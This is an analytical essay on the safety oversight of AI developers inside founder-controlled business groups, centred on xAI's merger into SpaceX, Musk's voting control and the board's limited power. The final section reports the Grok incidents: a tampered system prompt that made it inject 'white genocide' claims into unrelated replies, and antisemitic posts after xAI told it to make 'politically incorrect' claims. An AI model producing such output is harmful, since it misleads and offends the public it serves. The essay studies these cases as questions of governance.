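# Safety oversight when an AI developer belongs to a founder-controlled business group

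## Founder-controlled groups, deals between affiliates, and AI safety decisions

A business group is a set of legally separate companies controlled by one person, family or parent company. Each company has its own board and accounts, and often its own investors, but the companies are "accustomed to taking coordinated action", according to a definition quoted in *Business groups reconsidered* (Estrin). Such groups, which include Samsung, Hyundai and Tata, are common in most emerging markets and in some rich countries. In the data from *Business Groups in Emerging Markets* (Khanna and Yafeh, 2007), about a fifth of firms in Chile and two-thirds in Indonesia belonged to one. Some AI developers now do too. For example, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is part of SpaceX, where the founder Elon Musk has voting control.

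Safety decisions are decisions to train, release, restrict, pause or withdraw an AI system because of the harm it might do. Someone has to be able to make them against commercial pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system is under control only if a particular person can spot serious trouble, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what was done, and would face consequences for failing to act. In a founder-controlled group, it is unclear whether anyone but the founder fits that description. Most of the law and research on business groups is about how to stop controllers from taking investors' money, and only some of it applies to safety.

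### Keeping the votes while selling the profits

A share normally gives its holder a claim on part of a company's profits and a vote in choosing its directors. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to choose the board, however small or large its claim on the profits. Outside shareholders are all the others, except those tied to the controlling shareholder.

There are several ways for a founder to control a company while being entitled to only a small share of its profits. One is to hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes than other shares. If a founder keeps 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one, the founder outvotes everyone else by 100 to 90 with a tenth of the profits. Another way is to own ordinary shares through a chain of companies. Suppose the founder owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a second company,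 which owns half of the business at the bottom. The founder then controls that business with 12.5% of its profits (half of a half of a half), as Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) point out in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*.

Companies can also hold shares in each other. If two companies each own 40% of the other, and the founder owns 11% of each, the founder controls 51% of the votes in both but has a claim to about 18% of the profits. The gap can be wider in practice. Bebchuk and his co-authors cite figures from 1990 in which the holding company of Sweden's Wallenberg family had about 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux and less than 7% of the equity.

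American stock exchanges let controlled companies operate without a majority of independent directors. A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group has over half the votes for directors, and an independent director is one without the ties to management or the controller that the applicable rule forbids. In *The Cost of Control*, Donelson, Glenn and Yust (2025) studied filings from 2004 to 2017 and found that companies using this exemption had independent directors with less financial and industry expertise than those at similar firms, and paid them less. Their inside directors, typically executives, were better qualified than those at controlled companies that followed the ordinary rules, so the board's expertise was mostly among people who worked for the company.

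### Who gains when one affiliate buys from another

A company's affiliates are the companies that control it, the companies it controls, and other companies with the same controller. A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and its controller, directors, managers or affiliates. The following invented example shows why these deals worry investors.

A founder controls companies A and B, but owns 40% of A and only 15% of B. B buys something from A and overpays by $100 million. The founder gains $40 million through A and loses $15 million through B, and so comes out $25 million ahead. A's outside shareholders gain $60 million. The overpayment creates no value, so both gains come from B's outside shareholders, who lose $85 million.

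Economists call this tunnelling, which means moving value out of a company to benefit its controlling shareholder. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) traces the word to the Czech Republic and lists other forms, such as cheap asset sales, loan guarantees and business opportunities that the controller takes for himself. Propping means using one group company's resources to support a weaker one. One payment can do both. If A were close to bankruptcy, the $100 million would prop up A and tunnel value out of B. The usual test for both is whether the deal was at arm's length, meaning on terms that unconnected parties would have agreed.

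Now suppose there is no overpayment. A makes an AI model and B runs an app with millions of users. The founder wants the model in the app this month rather than after three more months of testing. Suppose that the early launch is worth $50 million to A in revenue, usage data and the prestige of a large customer, but that it also does $200 million of harm to users and other people, net of any benefit to them, and that B pays them $20 million of that in refunds and settlements.

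The founder gains $20 million through A and loses $3 million through B. A's outside shareholders gain $30 million, and B's lose $17 million. The people harmed bear $180 million of uncompensated damage. A could pay B $20 million to cover its costs, which would leave B's shareholders no worse off but change nothing for the users.

| Gain or loss, in millions of dollars | B overpays A | B launches A's model early | Early launch, and A covers B's costs |
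|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | +25 | +17 | +12 |
| A's outside shareholders | +60 | +30 | +18 |
| B's outside shareholders | −85 | −17 | 0 |
| Users and others harmed | 0 | −180 | −180 |

Two unconnected companies could make the same deal, so harm to users isn't unique to groups. But a group changes who has to agree. An independent B would lose $20 million by launching early without compensation, so its managers would have a reason to refuse or to insist on the testing. The founder bears 15% of B's loss and collects 40% of A's gain, and so comes out ahead even if B gets nothing, as long as B's own costs stay below about $133 million.

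Bebchuk and his co-authors derive a general version of this. Let α be the controller's share of a company's profits. If a worse project brings the controller some extra private benefit, the controller will choose it whenever its shortfall in total value is smaller than (1 − α)/α times that benefit. If the private benefit is worth 3% of the project's value, a controller who owns half the company will accept a shortfall of up to 3%, and one who owns a tenth will accept up to 27%. For a company like B, the worse project might be launching an affiliate's model now, and the better one might be waiting for the tests or buying a competitor's model.

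### Why a fair price does not show that a release is safe

Company law has ways to address the overpayment. The board can appoint a special committee of directors with no stake in the conflicted deal to negotiate or reject it. Google did this in 2012, when it planned to issue non-voting shares that would preserve its founders' control (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017, *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*). A company can also hold a majority-of-minority vote, in which the deal passes only if most of the shares held by outside shareholders are voted for it.

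Legal checks on deals between affiliates test whether the terms were fair to shareholders. Johnson and colleagues describe a case in which a French family built a warehouse through its own private company and leased it to SARL Peronnet, a company it controlled that also had a minority investor. The French court allowed the deal without asking whether the rent was fair. An American or British court, they write, would have been suspicious unless the family had an independent valuation of the lease or the approval of independent directors. Even that stricter court would have been examining the rent, and a valuer comparing rents has no reason to check whether a fire in the warehouse could spread to neighbouring buildings.

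The same is true of a licence for an AI model. In the version of the example where A covers B's costs, the price is fair, and a special committee and fully informed outside shareholders of both companies could approve the deal. But the $180 million of harm falls on people who have no vote. The timing of a product launch also looks like ordinary business strategy, and courts generally defer to directors on strategy when they see no conflict of interest. Bebchuk and Hamdani want some directors to answer to outside investors, but only for conflicted deals, and would leave strategy to the controller.

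An unfair price doesn't show that a release is dangerous, since an affiliate might pay double for a harmless model. But financial evidence does help show who was able to refuse. If a board couldn't refuse a bad price, it probably couldn't have refused a dangerous release. Being able to refuse a bad price is weaker evidence that a board could refuse a dangerous release, because it may have lawyers and procedures for prices and nothing comparable for safety.

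### Five ways a group might distort a safety decision

The following five hypotheses describe ways founder control might weaken safety judgement, each of which one can look for in practice. The research behind them is mostly about money, and the AI cases may or may not support them.

**An affiliate may be unable to refuse a founder's model.** An outside buyer with doubts about a model can ask for test results, delay, or go to a competitor, which gives the developer a reason to test. An affiliate whose board the founder chose may have none of these options. Johnson and colleagues describe an Italian machinery maker, Marcilli, whose two minority shareholders complained that its Swiss parent let it export only through the parent, at too high a markup. The court declined to appoint an investigator because it considered the parent's influence consistent with a group policy. If affiliates are less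 able to refuse, they should adopt a founder's models sooner and with fewer conditions than unconnected buyers do. An affiliate holding back a model over safety would be strong evidence against this hypothesis.

**A developer may depend on group money.** In 1999 Lee Kun Hee, whose family controlled Samsung, used part of his own fortune to pay the debts of the nearly bankrupt Samsung Motors. *Propping and Tunnelling* (Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, 2003) compares such rescues to a "soft budget constraint", in which a state-owned firm expects the government to bail it out. An AI developer funded this way has less need of outside lenders and investors, who might have asked difficult questions, and whoever provides the money can set the timetable. But the same money could pay for months of extra testing, so the claim that group funding rushes a developer needs evidence that the money came with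 a deadline. The support also may not last. In the paper's model, which is meant for countries with weak investor protection, the controller rescues a firm after a moderately bad shock but is more likely to abandon it after a very bad one.

**Shared staff and directors may not judge independently.** The person who reviews A's model on behalf of B may also work for A, or hope to. *Beyond Beholden* (Lin, 2019) examines special committees that negotiated with controlling shareholders buying out the other investors between 2000 and 2014. Of 77 controllers, 28 later gave at least one committee member a post at another of their companies. Among individuals who controlled several public firms, 87% had repeat ties with someone on the committee. Three months after one buyout by the investor Ronald Perelman closed, the committee's chairman was invited to join the board of another company that Perelman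 part-owned. These figures show that such rewards are common, but not that directors who hoped for them bargained less hard. A safety reviewer with a career inside one founder's companies would face a similar temptation.

**The founder can remove people who object.** Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that independent directors in controlled companies have weak reasons to resist the controller, who decides who joins the board and who stays. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured a related factor, the fraction of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. As that fraction rose, the chief executive's pay went up and their job depended less on results. The presence of independent directors who predated the chief executive predicted good monitoring better than the total number of independent directors did. A company still run by its founder has almost no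 directors who predate the chief executive. For an AI developer, the relevant evidence is what happened to people who opposed a release, and whether anyone but the founder could have dismissed them.

**The group may divide liability among its companies.** Shareholders, including parent companies, can usually lose no more than they put in. Cascino and Correia (2025) note in *Behind the Corporate Veil* that oil companies often place each drilling site in its own subsidiary for this reason. They studied groups whose home countries began to require reports on environmental and social matters. Harmful incidents then became rarer at the parent companies and more frequent at their subsidiaries, especially in countries where courts were less likely to hold the parent responsible. Incidents across whole groups still fell. An AI group might train a model in one company, release it through a second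 and sell it through a third. An injured user might then find that the company at fault isn't the one with the money.

### The case for groups and for founder control

There is a serious argument that groups make AI safer. Khanna and Yafeh review evidence that groups supply things their members couldn't easily get elsewhere. Hyundai set up a training centre for technical staff and an applied research institute for the whole group. The Indian group Tata has backed new ventures over longer horizons than American private equity funds typically do. An AI group could likewise pay for one strong safety team and lend it to every affiliate, and an affiliate using the model in its own products could report failures without negotiating a contract first. Khanna and Yafeh think groups may be most useful where outside markets are underdeveloped. Independent testing of frontier AI is still a young industry,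 which makes a good in-house team more valuable.

Reputation also works in a group's favour. Investors in early twentieth-century Britain treated a company's link to a family-controlled merchant house as a mark of quality, and a founder whose name is attached to five companies has more to lose from a disaster at one of them. Krammer (2024), in *Beacons not burdens*, compared several thousand firms across countries and found that group members had better social performance than independent firms. But the advantage was smaller in more diversified and hierarchical groups, and a founder's group that spans rockets, cars and chatbots is likely to be both.

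The strongest argument for founder control is that it can protect a cautious founder from investors. Goshen and Hamdani argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that entrepreneurs value control because it lets them pursue a strategy they sincerely believe in when investors may not share the belief. Their argument is about profitable strategies, but it extends to caution. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier AI, and Musk replied that "Dario is right". Impatient shareholders could remove a chief executive who acted on that view without having voting control, but they could not vote out a founder with most of the votes, even one who held back a model for a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the capital behind AI companies as a bet on speed, so this protection has some value,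 although it does not slow competitors.

Secure control protects a founder who wants to go faster just as well as one who wants to slow down, so the outcome depends more on one person's judgement. The summary of *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* also relies on the controller having a large equity stake, which ties the founder's fortunes to those of other investors. That tie is much weaker when the founder receives only 12.5% of the profits of a company at the bottom of an ownership chain.

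Khanna and Yafeh's evidence against groups is mixed too. They report systematic evidence of tunnelling in India and South Korea, but add that some of the suspicious deals might be a way for group members to insure one another. One Korean study found that groups put too much money into affiliates with poor prospects. Groups have often won favours from governments, and some capture their regulators as they grow, which would be a serious problem for AI oversight. Khanna and Yafeh found surprisingly little research on monopoly power. They conclude that there is "no clear verdict", and warn that comparisons between group and non-group firms can mislead because firms don't end up in groups at random.

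There are far too few AI developers inside founder-controlled groups for statistics of this kind. Better evidence is a specific release that someone other than the founder delayed or stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same standard to any AI company, treating a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

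## xAI inside SpaceX: the mergers, the affiliate deals and the founder's voting control

Elon Musk has run xAI, which develops Grok, since March 2023. At first it was separate from the other companies he controlled, including SpaceX, which launches rockets and sells Starlink satellite internet, and X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI bought X in March 2025, SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX listed on the stock market that June. Grok's development and the rocket business now share a board and a budget.

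Much of what outsiders know about the arrangement comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus filed on 3 June. It describes the charter and bylaws that SpaceX planned to adopt on listing. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on 15 June, reports changes to the company's charter or bylaws and to its board or senior officers.

### Two mergers with Musk on both sides

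Musk announced the first merger on 28 March 2025 in a post on X. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion minus $12 billion of debt). xAI paid in its own shares, so at those values X's owners received about 29% of the combined company.

The second merger took effect on 2 February 2026. It valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners got about a fifth of the combined company. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share ($75.46 divided by $526.59). Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, had invested $2 billion in xAI, and its listed holding in SpaceX is consistent with these terms. At $75.46 a share, and after SpaceX's five-for-one share split in May, that investment would have become about 18,990,000 SpaceX shares, and SpaceX lists Tesla's holding as 18,990,195.

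Musk was a director and chief technology officer of X, chief executive of xAI, and chief executive and chairman of SpaceX. SpaceX accounted for both mergers as deals between companies "under common control". In the prospectus section on related persons, SpaceX does not name anyone who negotiated for either side or mention a special committee or majority-of-minority vote.

Outside shareholders could not have won an ordinary vote against Musk, and they could not sell their shares on a stock exchange if they disliked the terms, because SpaceX was not yet listed. Unhappy shareholders in a private company can usually sue, and in some mergers they can ask a court to value their shares. But SpaceX's shareholders would have struggled to judge the price because the company published no accounts. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, used regulatory filings and third-party data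 to estimate that SpaceX had earned about $7.5 billion in 2025 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

The price mattered a lot to anyone who owned only one of the companies. If xAI had really been worth $150 billion, the combined company would have been worth $1,150 billion, and xAI's owners would have received a fifth of it, or $230 billion. The extra $80 billion would have come from SpaceX's owners, who would have lost 8% of the value of their shares. Musk owned part of both companies, so the price would have made no difference to him if he had owned the same percentage of each. If he had owned a larger percentage of xAI, he would have gained from the overpricing.

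It's hard to tell whether SpaceX overpaid for xAI. According to Semafor, Starlink made adjusted profits of $7.1 billion in 2025, while the AI arm, which includes X and Grok, lost $1.2 billion. That looks like propping, but buyers of AI companies pay for expected growth, so xAI's current losses don't settle what it was worth. SpaceX later sold shares in its listing at $135, about 28% above the split-adjusted merger price, but a high price for the whole company can't show how the two sets of owners should have divided it. The accounts won't show whether SpaceX overpaid either. A company that overpays for an unconnected business may later have to write down the excess, but in a merger under common control the buyer carries over the old book values, so there is no excess to write down.

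This evidence is all financial, but it bears on safety because, as far as outsiders can see, nobody except Musk could have turned down either merger. Before March 2025, X was also a separate company that could, at least on paper, have declined to carry Grok.

### Deals with Tesla and with a director's firm

SpaceX must disclose deals worth more than $120,000 with its directors, executives, large shareholders and their affiliates. The main deals relevant to AI are below, along with two joint projects for which SpaceX's related-persons section gives no terms.

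| Deal | Amounts disclosed | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| xAI buys from Tesla | $191 million in 2024, $506 million in 2025, $303 million in January–April 2026 | $269 million of the 2026 figure was for Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries |
| The rest of SpaceX buys from Tesla | $11 million in 2023, $4 million in 2024, $147 million in 2025, $4 million in January–April 2026 | Commercial, licensing and support agreements |
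| Tesla owns SpaceX shares | 18,990,195 shares, less than 1% of the company | Worth about $2.6 billion at the offer price |
| xAI leases equipment from Valor | $20.2 billion over the life of three leases; $885 million paid in 2025 and $1,917 million in January–April 2026 | Computing and related equipment |
| Macrohard, with Tesla | None | Software for AI agents |
| Terafab, with Tesla and Intel | None | Chip manufacturing |

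The biggest of these deals by far is with Valor, the investment firm of Antonio Gracias, who has been a SpaceX director since 2010. Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) calls him a longtime ally of Musk and puts his funds' economic stake at 4%, the second-largest that SpaceX disclosed. Valor leased equipment to xAI before the merger, while Gracias sat on the board of SpaceX, which was about to buy xAI. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees the lease payments. If the guarantor is SpaceX itself, the merger made those payments much more secure for Valor.

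The Tesla deals are smaller, and Musk's financial interest in them mostly favors SpaceX. He owns about 46% of SpaceX's shares, or about 40% excluding performance shares he hasn't yet earned, and about 20% of Tesla's. If Tesla undercharged SpaceX by $100 million for batteries, he would gain about $46 million through SpaceX and lose about $20 million through Tesla. On these numbers, Tesla's outside shareholders have the most reason to check the prices.

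SpaceX says its own agreements with Tesla are on terms "no less favorable to SpaceX" than unaffiliated parties would generally get. This assurance would hold even if Tesla were charging too little. The description of xAI's purchases, which are much larger, includes no such assurance.

SpaceX's later Megapack purchases came to $295 million between April and June, according to its August quarterly report as relayed in Basenor's *SpaceX Q2 2026* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories. SpaceX had already disclosed $269 million for April alone, so about $26 million of the total is new.

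Business News Orange County (2026) describes Macrohard as an agentic AI platform that Tesla and SpaceX are developing together, and Terafab as a project with Intel to make chips for uses that include Tesla's robots. In its section on related persons, SpaceX does not state who owns the software, who gets the chips when there aren't enough, or who can halt an agent that misbehaves, and for these two joint projects those terms may matter more than prices.

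SpaceX planned to adopt a policy when it listed that would have its audit committee approve or reject deals with related persons. A committee member with an interest in a deal can't take part, and Gracias isn't a member. But the policy doesn't require deals to meet an arm's-length test. The committee considers whatever facts it finds relevant, and some types of deal are approved in advance.

### How far xAI depends on the rest of the group

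Valor's leases supply computing equipment and Tesla's batteries help to power the data centres, but much of the money comes from elsewhere in SpaceX. Fortune (2026) calls the connectivity business, which is mainly Starlink, the company's big cash source. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 66% higher than a year earlier, but SpaceX as a whole lost $541 million in the quarter. SpaceX made capital investments of $18.4 billion, against revenue of $7.8 billion, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). Some of that went on rockets and satellites, but no company can fund spending at that rate from its own revenue for long. The listing covered the shortfall, raising about $75 billion before fees from the 555,555,555 shares in the original offer.

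An independent xAI would have had to raise this kind of money from lenders and investors, as it did before the merger. Now Musk and a board he chooses decide how to divide the group's money. That fits the worry that group funding frees a developer from awkward questions. However, a listed SpaceX has to publish quarterly accounts and describe its risks, which xAI didn't have to do as a private company.

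It is less clear whether the money also pushes xAI to release models sooner. In early 2026 the Valor leases cost about $480 million a month, and those payments would continue if xAI paused a model for three months. Any developer with long leases has that problem, though, and a rich parent makes a pause easier to afford. SpaceX describes no release deadline attached to the leases, and evidence of one would have to come from inside the company.

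Musk's pay gives him another reason to build more AI capacity. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced an award he had received from xAI with 302 million performance shares, worth about $41 billion at the offer price if he earns them all. He gets them in stages as the company's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, but only if SpaceX also completes data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. A separate award of a billion shares depends on market value and on a human colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. As SpaceX describes them, neither award has a condition about AI safety. The goals are so remote that they probably don't affect the timing of any particular Grok release.

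### Who could overrule Musk

SpaceX's Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Before the listing, SpaceX estimated that Musk would have 82.4% of the votes, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares used their option to buy more. SpaceX later announced that they had used it in full. Semafor's figure of 85% comes from an earlier filing. About a fifth of the votes come from 1.3 billion performance shares that Musk can already vote but hasn't earned. Without them he would still have about 78%.

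Class B shareholders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which comes to five on a board of eight or nine. All shareholders vote together on the rest. Since Musk has about 92% of the Class B shares and over 82% of the combined vote, he can choose every director.

The 51% rule would start to matter if Musk sold shares. Class B shares generally turn into Class A when their owner sells them. If Musk sold every share he has earned and kept only the unearned ones, he would have about 45% of the combined votes, based on the share counts in the prospectus, and could lose an ordinary shareholder vote. But he would have about 73% of the remaining Class B shares, so he would still choose most of the board. He has agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the listing, and he may never sell this many. Still, the case for founder control relies on the founder having a large equity stake,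 and SpaceX's charter doesn't require Musk to keep any earned shares.

A board's main power over a chief executive is normally the power to dismiss them. SpaceX's board lacks that power because, under the company's charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He can also remove any other director, with or without cause. He doesn't need to call a meeting or give notice, because holders of enough votes can act by written consent.

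If most of the directors voted to hold back a new Grok model, they would be acting within their formal authority, since the board supervises the business. But Musk could replace them the same day and have the new board reverse the decision. Replacing them would be embarrassing, might hurt the share price and would reveal that the directors had been worried. Those consequences might deter him, but the directors couldn't stop him if he were willing to accept them.

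An outside shareholder who wanted a vote on something like a report about AI safety would need to have owned $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for at least six months. The shareholder would also have to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of that power, so no one could meet this rule without soliciting him.

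The Federal Aviation Administration generally licenses rocket launches one at a time and can attach safety conditions, so a regulator outside SpaceX can stop Musk from launching a rocket. SpaceX describes no equivalent licence for its AI models. It lists laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety among the rules for its AI products, and calls their scope and enforcement uncertain.

### Suing over a conflicted deal or a dangerous release

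Shareholders who think that directors have damaged a company can sue on its behalf in a derivative suit. SpaceX's bylaws allow this only for shareholders who together own at least 3% of its shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Of the holders in the prospectus's ownership table, only Gracias's funds and Musk own that much on their own. Musk would often be the defendant, and Gracias's firm is the counterparty in the largest conflicted deal.

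A group of big funds might still reach 3%. It would then face two sections of the Texas Business Organizations Code:

- **Section 21.419** presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in line with the law and the company's own rules. The shareholders have to rebut at least one of these presumptions. They also have to prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of law.
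- **Section 21.418** covers conflicts of interest. A director or officer isn't liable for a deal just because he had an interest in it. The shareholders have to meet the tests in section 21.419 here too.

SpaceX's shareholders therefore can't count on American courts to be as suspicious of a controller's deals with his own company as Johnson and colleagues expected. If SpaceX paid Valor twice the market rate because its directors were careless, shareholders who sued would probably lose.

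The same holds for a dangerous release. Directors who approved a model after a five-minute discussion, without asking for test results, might be grossly careless and still face little risk from shareholder lawsuits. But they would be exposed to liability if they knew that the release broke a safety law. A specific legal duty to test a model or report an incident could therefore create liability for directors where a general duty of care doesn't.

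The bylaws also limit where and how shareholders can bring claims. Most disputes must go to the Texas Business Court. If a court refuses to transfer a case there, the case goes to arbitration in Houston, and any later court filings about the award must be sealed as far as the law allows. Shareholders give up jury trials and can't bring class actions unless SpaceX agrees. SpaceX warns that a court might refuse to enforce some of these provisions. The secrecy matters for safety because shareholder lawsuits are one way internal warnings become public.

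These bylaws bind only the company's owners and managers, so a user injured by Grok can sue in the ordinary way, and a regulator can investigate.

### The directors and their responsibilities

SpaceX had eight directors at its listing. Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist, joined on 16 June as an independent director and a member of the audit committee, as Gibson (2026), in *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board*, reported. Donald Harrison, a Google executive who had been a director since 2015, resigned in November, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections* (2026). He reportedly had no disagreement with the company. That left these eight:

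| Director | Joined the board | Other connections | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2002 | Chief executive of Tesla; runs Neuralink and The Boring Company | None |
| Luke Nosek | 2008 | Co-founder of PayPal, as is Musk; former director of DeepMind | Compensation and nominating |
| Gwynne Shotwell | 2009 | President of SpaceX | None |
| Steve Jurvetson | 2009 | Tesla director, 2009–2020 | Audit |
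| Antonio Gracias | 2010 | Head of Valor; Tesla director, 2007–2021; director of Neuralink and The Boring Company | Compensation and nominating |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | February 2026 | Tesla director | Compensation and nominating (chair) |
| Randy Glein | February 2026 | SpaceX board observer from 2009 | Audit (chair) |
| Roelof Botha | June 2026 | Longtime ally of Musk, according to Gibson | Audit |

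As a controlled company, SpaceX doesn't need a majority of independent directors, but it counts most of its board as independent anyway (Nosek, Jurvetson, Ehrenpreis, Glein and Botha). It does use its exemption from the independence requirements for the committee that recommends directors and sets executives' pay, which includes Gracias.

Being classed as independent is weak evidence that a director would stand up to Musk. The stock exchange's test mainly covers ties to SpaceX, so Ehrenpreis can pass it while serving on Tesla's board with Musk. All the outside directors joined after Musk became chief executive, so the board is entirely co-opted by the measure Coles and colleagues used. But several of them have known the company for well over a decade and have large investments in it, which gives them good reasons to speak up about a decision that might wreck it.

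All six outside directors are professional investors. Harrison had been the only outside director who wasn't. Nosek served on the board of the AI developer DeepMind before Google bought it, but none of the biographies in the prospectus mentions work on AI safety.

Neither standing committee has AI safety among its listed duties. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the auditors and compliance with laws and regulations. Its compliance role could include AI safety laws such as California's SB 53, which SpaceX names as a possible source of obligations. The full board oversees the company's most significant risks, which would presumably include a dangerous model, but it leaves managing them to executives. The board can also set up other committees. It appointed a special committee to negotiate a possible merger with Tesla, and could appoint one to review frontier models.

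### Investors' objections and SpaceX's reasons

The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many American public pension funds, has opposed structures like SpaceX's for years. It favours one vote per share and asks companies that list with unequal votes to phase them out within seven years. It also objects to bylaws that restrict where shareholders can sue or force them into arbitration. SpaceX's charter and bylaws conflict with all of these policies. Class B shareholders keep their right to elect most of the board for as long as any Class B shares exist. Musk can pass his Class B shares to family members and certain trusts without losing the extra votes, so his heirs could end up in charge of Grok.

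SpaceX says some of its rules are meant to discourage coercive takeovers and low bids, and to make would-be buyers negotiate with the board. It says its rules on courts and arbitration will make the application of Texas law more consistent, and that limits on directors' liability help it attract good people. The only reason it gives for having Musk as both chairman and chief executive is that the board considers this appropriate at present.

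SpaceX's point about recruiting directors is reasonable. Its takeover argument is weak for now, because nobody can buy the company against the wishes of a founder who holds 82% of the votes. The argument would make more sense if he sold most of his shares. A better defence of the structure, which SpaceX doesn't make in that part of the prospectus, is that secure control lets the founder pursue a plan to settle Mars that ordinary shareholders might never accept.

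The pension funds' proposals would improve safety less than one might hope, because equal votes would make it as easy to replace a cautious chief executive as a reckless one. Their objections to arbitration and to the limits on lawsuits seem more useful, because lawsuits in open court would help expose safety problems regardless of what shareholders wanted to do about them.

### Whether the merger removed the conflict between xAI and SpaceX

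The best argument for the merger is that it gave xAI and SpaceX the same owners. If SpaceX lends xAI money at too low a rate, or gives it free computing power, SpaceX's shareholders gain through xAI what they lose through SpaceX, so these deals can no longer move value from one company's shareholders to the other's.

A merger can also help with safety. In the invented early-launch example, the founder came out ahead as long as the launch cost the app company less than about $133 million. If the two companies merge, the founder has the same share of the gain and the cost, so the launch pays only if it costs less than the $50 million it brings in. A merged company would therefore hold back a launch that would lead to $100 million in refunds and settlements, which would have gone ahead while the companies were separate.

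In the original example, however, the app company paid for only $20 million of the harm. A merged company would make $30 million from that launch, so it would still have a financial reason to go ahead. Merging makes a company take account only of the harm it has to pay for.

A failure by Grok may cost SpaceX more than it would have cost xAI alone. The US government is one of SpaceX's most important customers, and it can bar contractors from new work for breaking its rules. If a failure by Grok led to such a ban, SpaceX could lose rocket launches as well as AI contracts. This gives executives in the rocket business a reason to care about what Grok does, although they have no more power to overrule Musk than anyone else.

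The merger also had drawbacks. Dealings between xAI and the rest of SpaceX are now internal, so SpaceX doesn't have to list them as related-party transactions. Investors can see roughly what the AI business earns and loses, but they may not see what it gets from the rest of the company or on what terms. xAI also still has its own subsidiaries, and an injured user might have a claim against one that has little money, while Valor has a guarantee for its lease payments.

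Tesla is still a separate company. Its merger talks with SpaceX ended in December 2026 after special committees failed to agree on a price, as Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026) reported from the companies' filings. The old conflict of interest over battery sales therefore remains, and it could grow. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* describes a Tesla solar factory meant to supply equipment for SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit.

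The two companies both work on AI and may also compete for the same chips, engineers and projects. Musk runs both, and Ehrenpreis is a director of both. Musk can often decide which company gets a new AI project, because SpaceX's charter gives up its claim to many business opportunities that come to its directors. SpaceX keeps its claim to opportunities that reach them solely in their SpaceX roles, but that would be hard to prove for someone who runs both companies.

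This conflict bears most directly on safety in Macrohard. If the software turned out to be dangerous, either company might want to stop while the other wanted to continue. Musk can remove SpaceX's directors on his own, but he holds about a fifth of Tesla's shares and would need other shareholders' support to replace its directors. Tesla's directors therefore have more freedom to refuse him.

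## Grok's release on X, in Tesla cars and to the US government

Tesla's directors had a chance to use that freedom in July 2025. Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for most of a day before xAI switched it off, and four days later Tesla began installing it in cars. The US government was considering Grok at the same time, so Tesla's reaction to the failure can be compared with that of buyers outside Musk's group. There had been an earlier incident in May, and a much more harmful one followed that winter, when people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

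xAI already owned X in all three episodes, so X could not turn Grok away as an independent platform might have.

### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

A chatbot's system prompt is the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Anyone with access to the prompt can change the chatbot's behaviour in minutes, without retraining the model. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok's account on X. Grok then began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about other things.

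xAI called this an unauthorised modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement that IT-Online reprinted. The company published the statement about two days after the change. It didn't reveal what had happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out.

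xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These were sensible fixes for a basic weakness, which was that one or a few people could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval. The replies were inflammatory, but it is hard to point to a particular person they injured, and no regulator appears to have penalised xAI for them.

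### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Seven weeks later Grok failed again, this time after changes that xAI did not call unauthorised. The dates below come mainly from Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* and EVXL's *Tesla Rolls Out Grok AI Integration in Vehicles with 2025.26 Software Update* (2025).

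| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that Grok has improved "significantly". Over the holiday weekend, xAI instructs Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims |
| 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific time | An xAI code update brings a set of old instructions back into use |
| 8 July, about 3 pm | xAI temporarily disables Grok on X |
| 9 July | Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" |
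| 10 July | Musk says Grok will be in Tesla cars "next week at the latest" |
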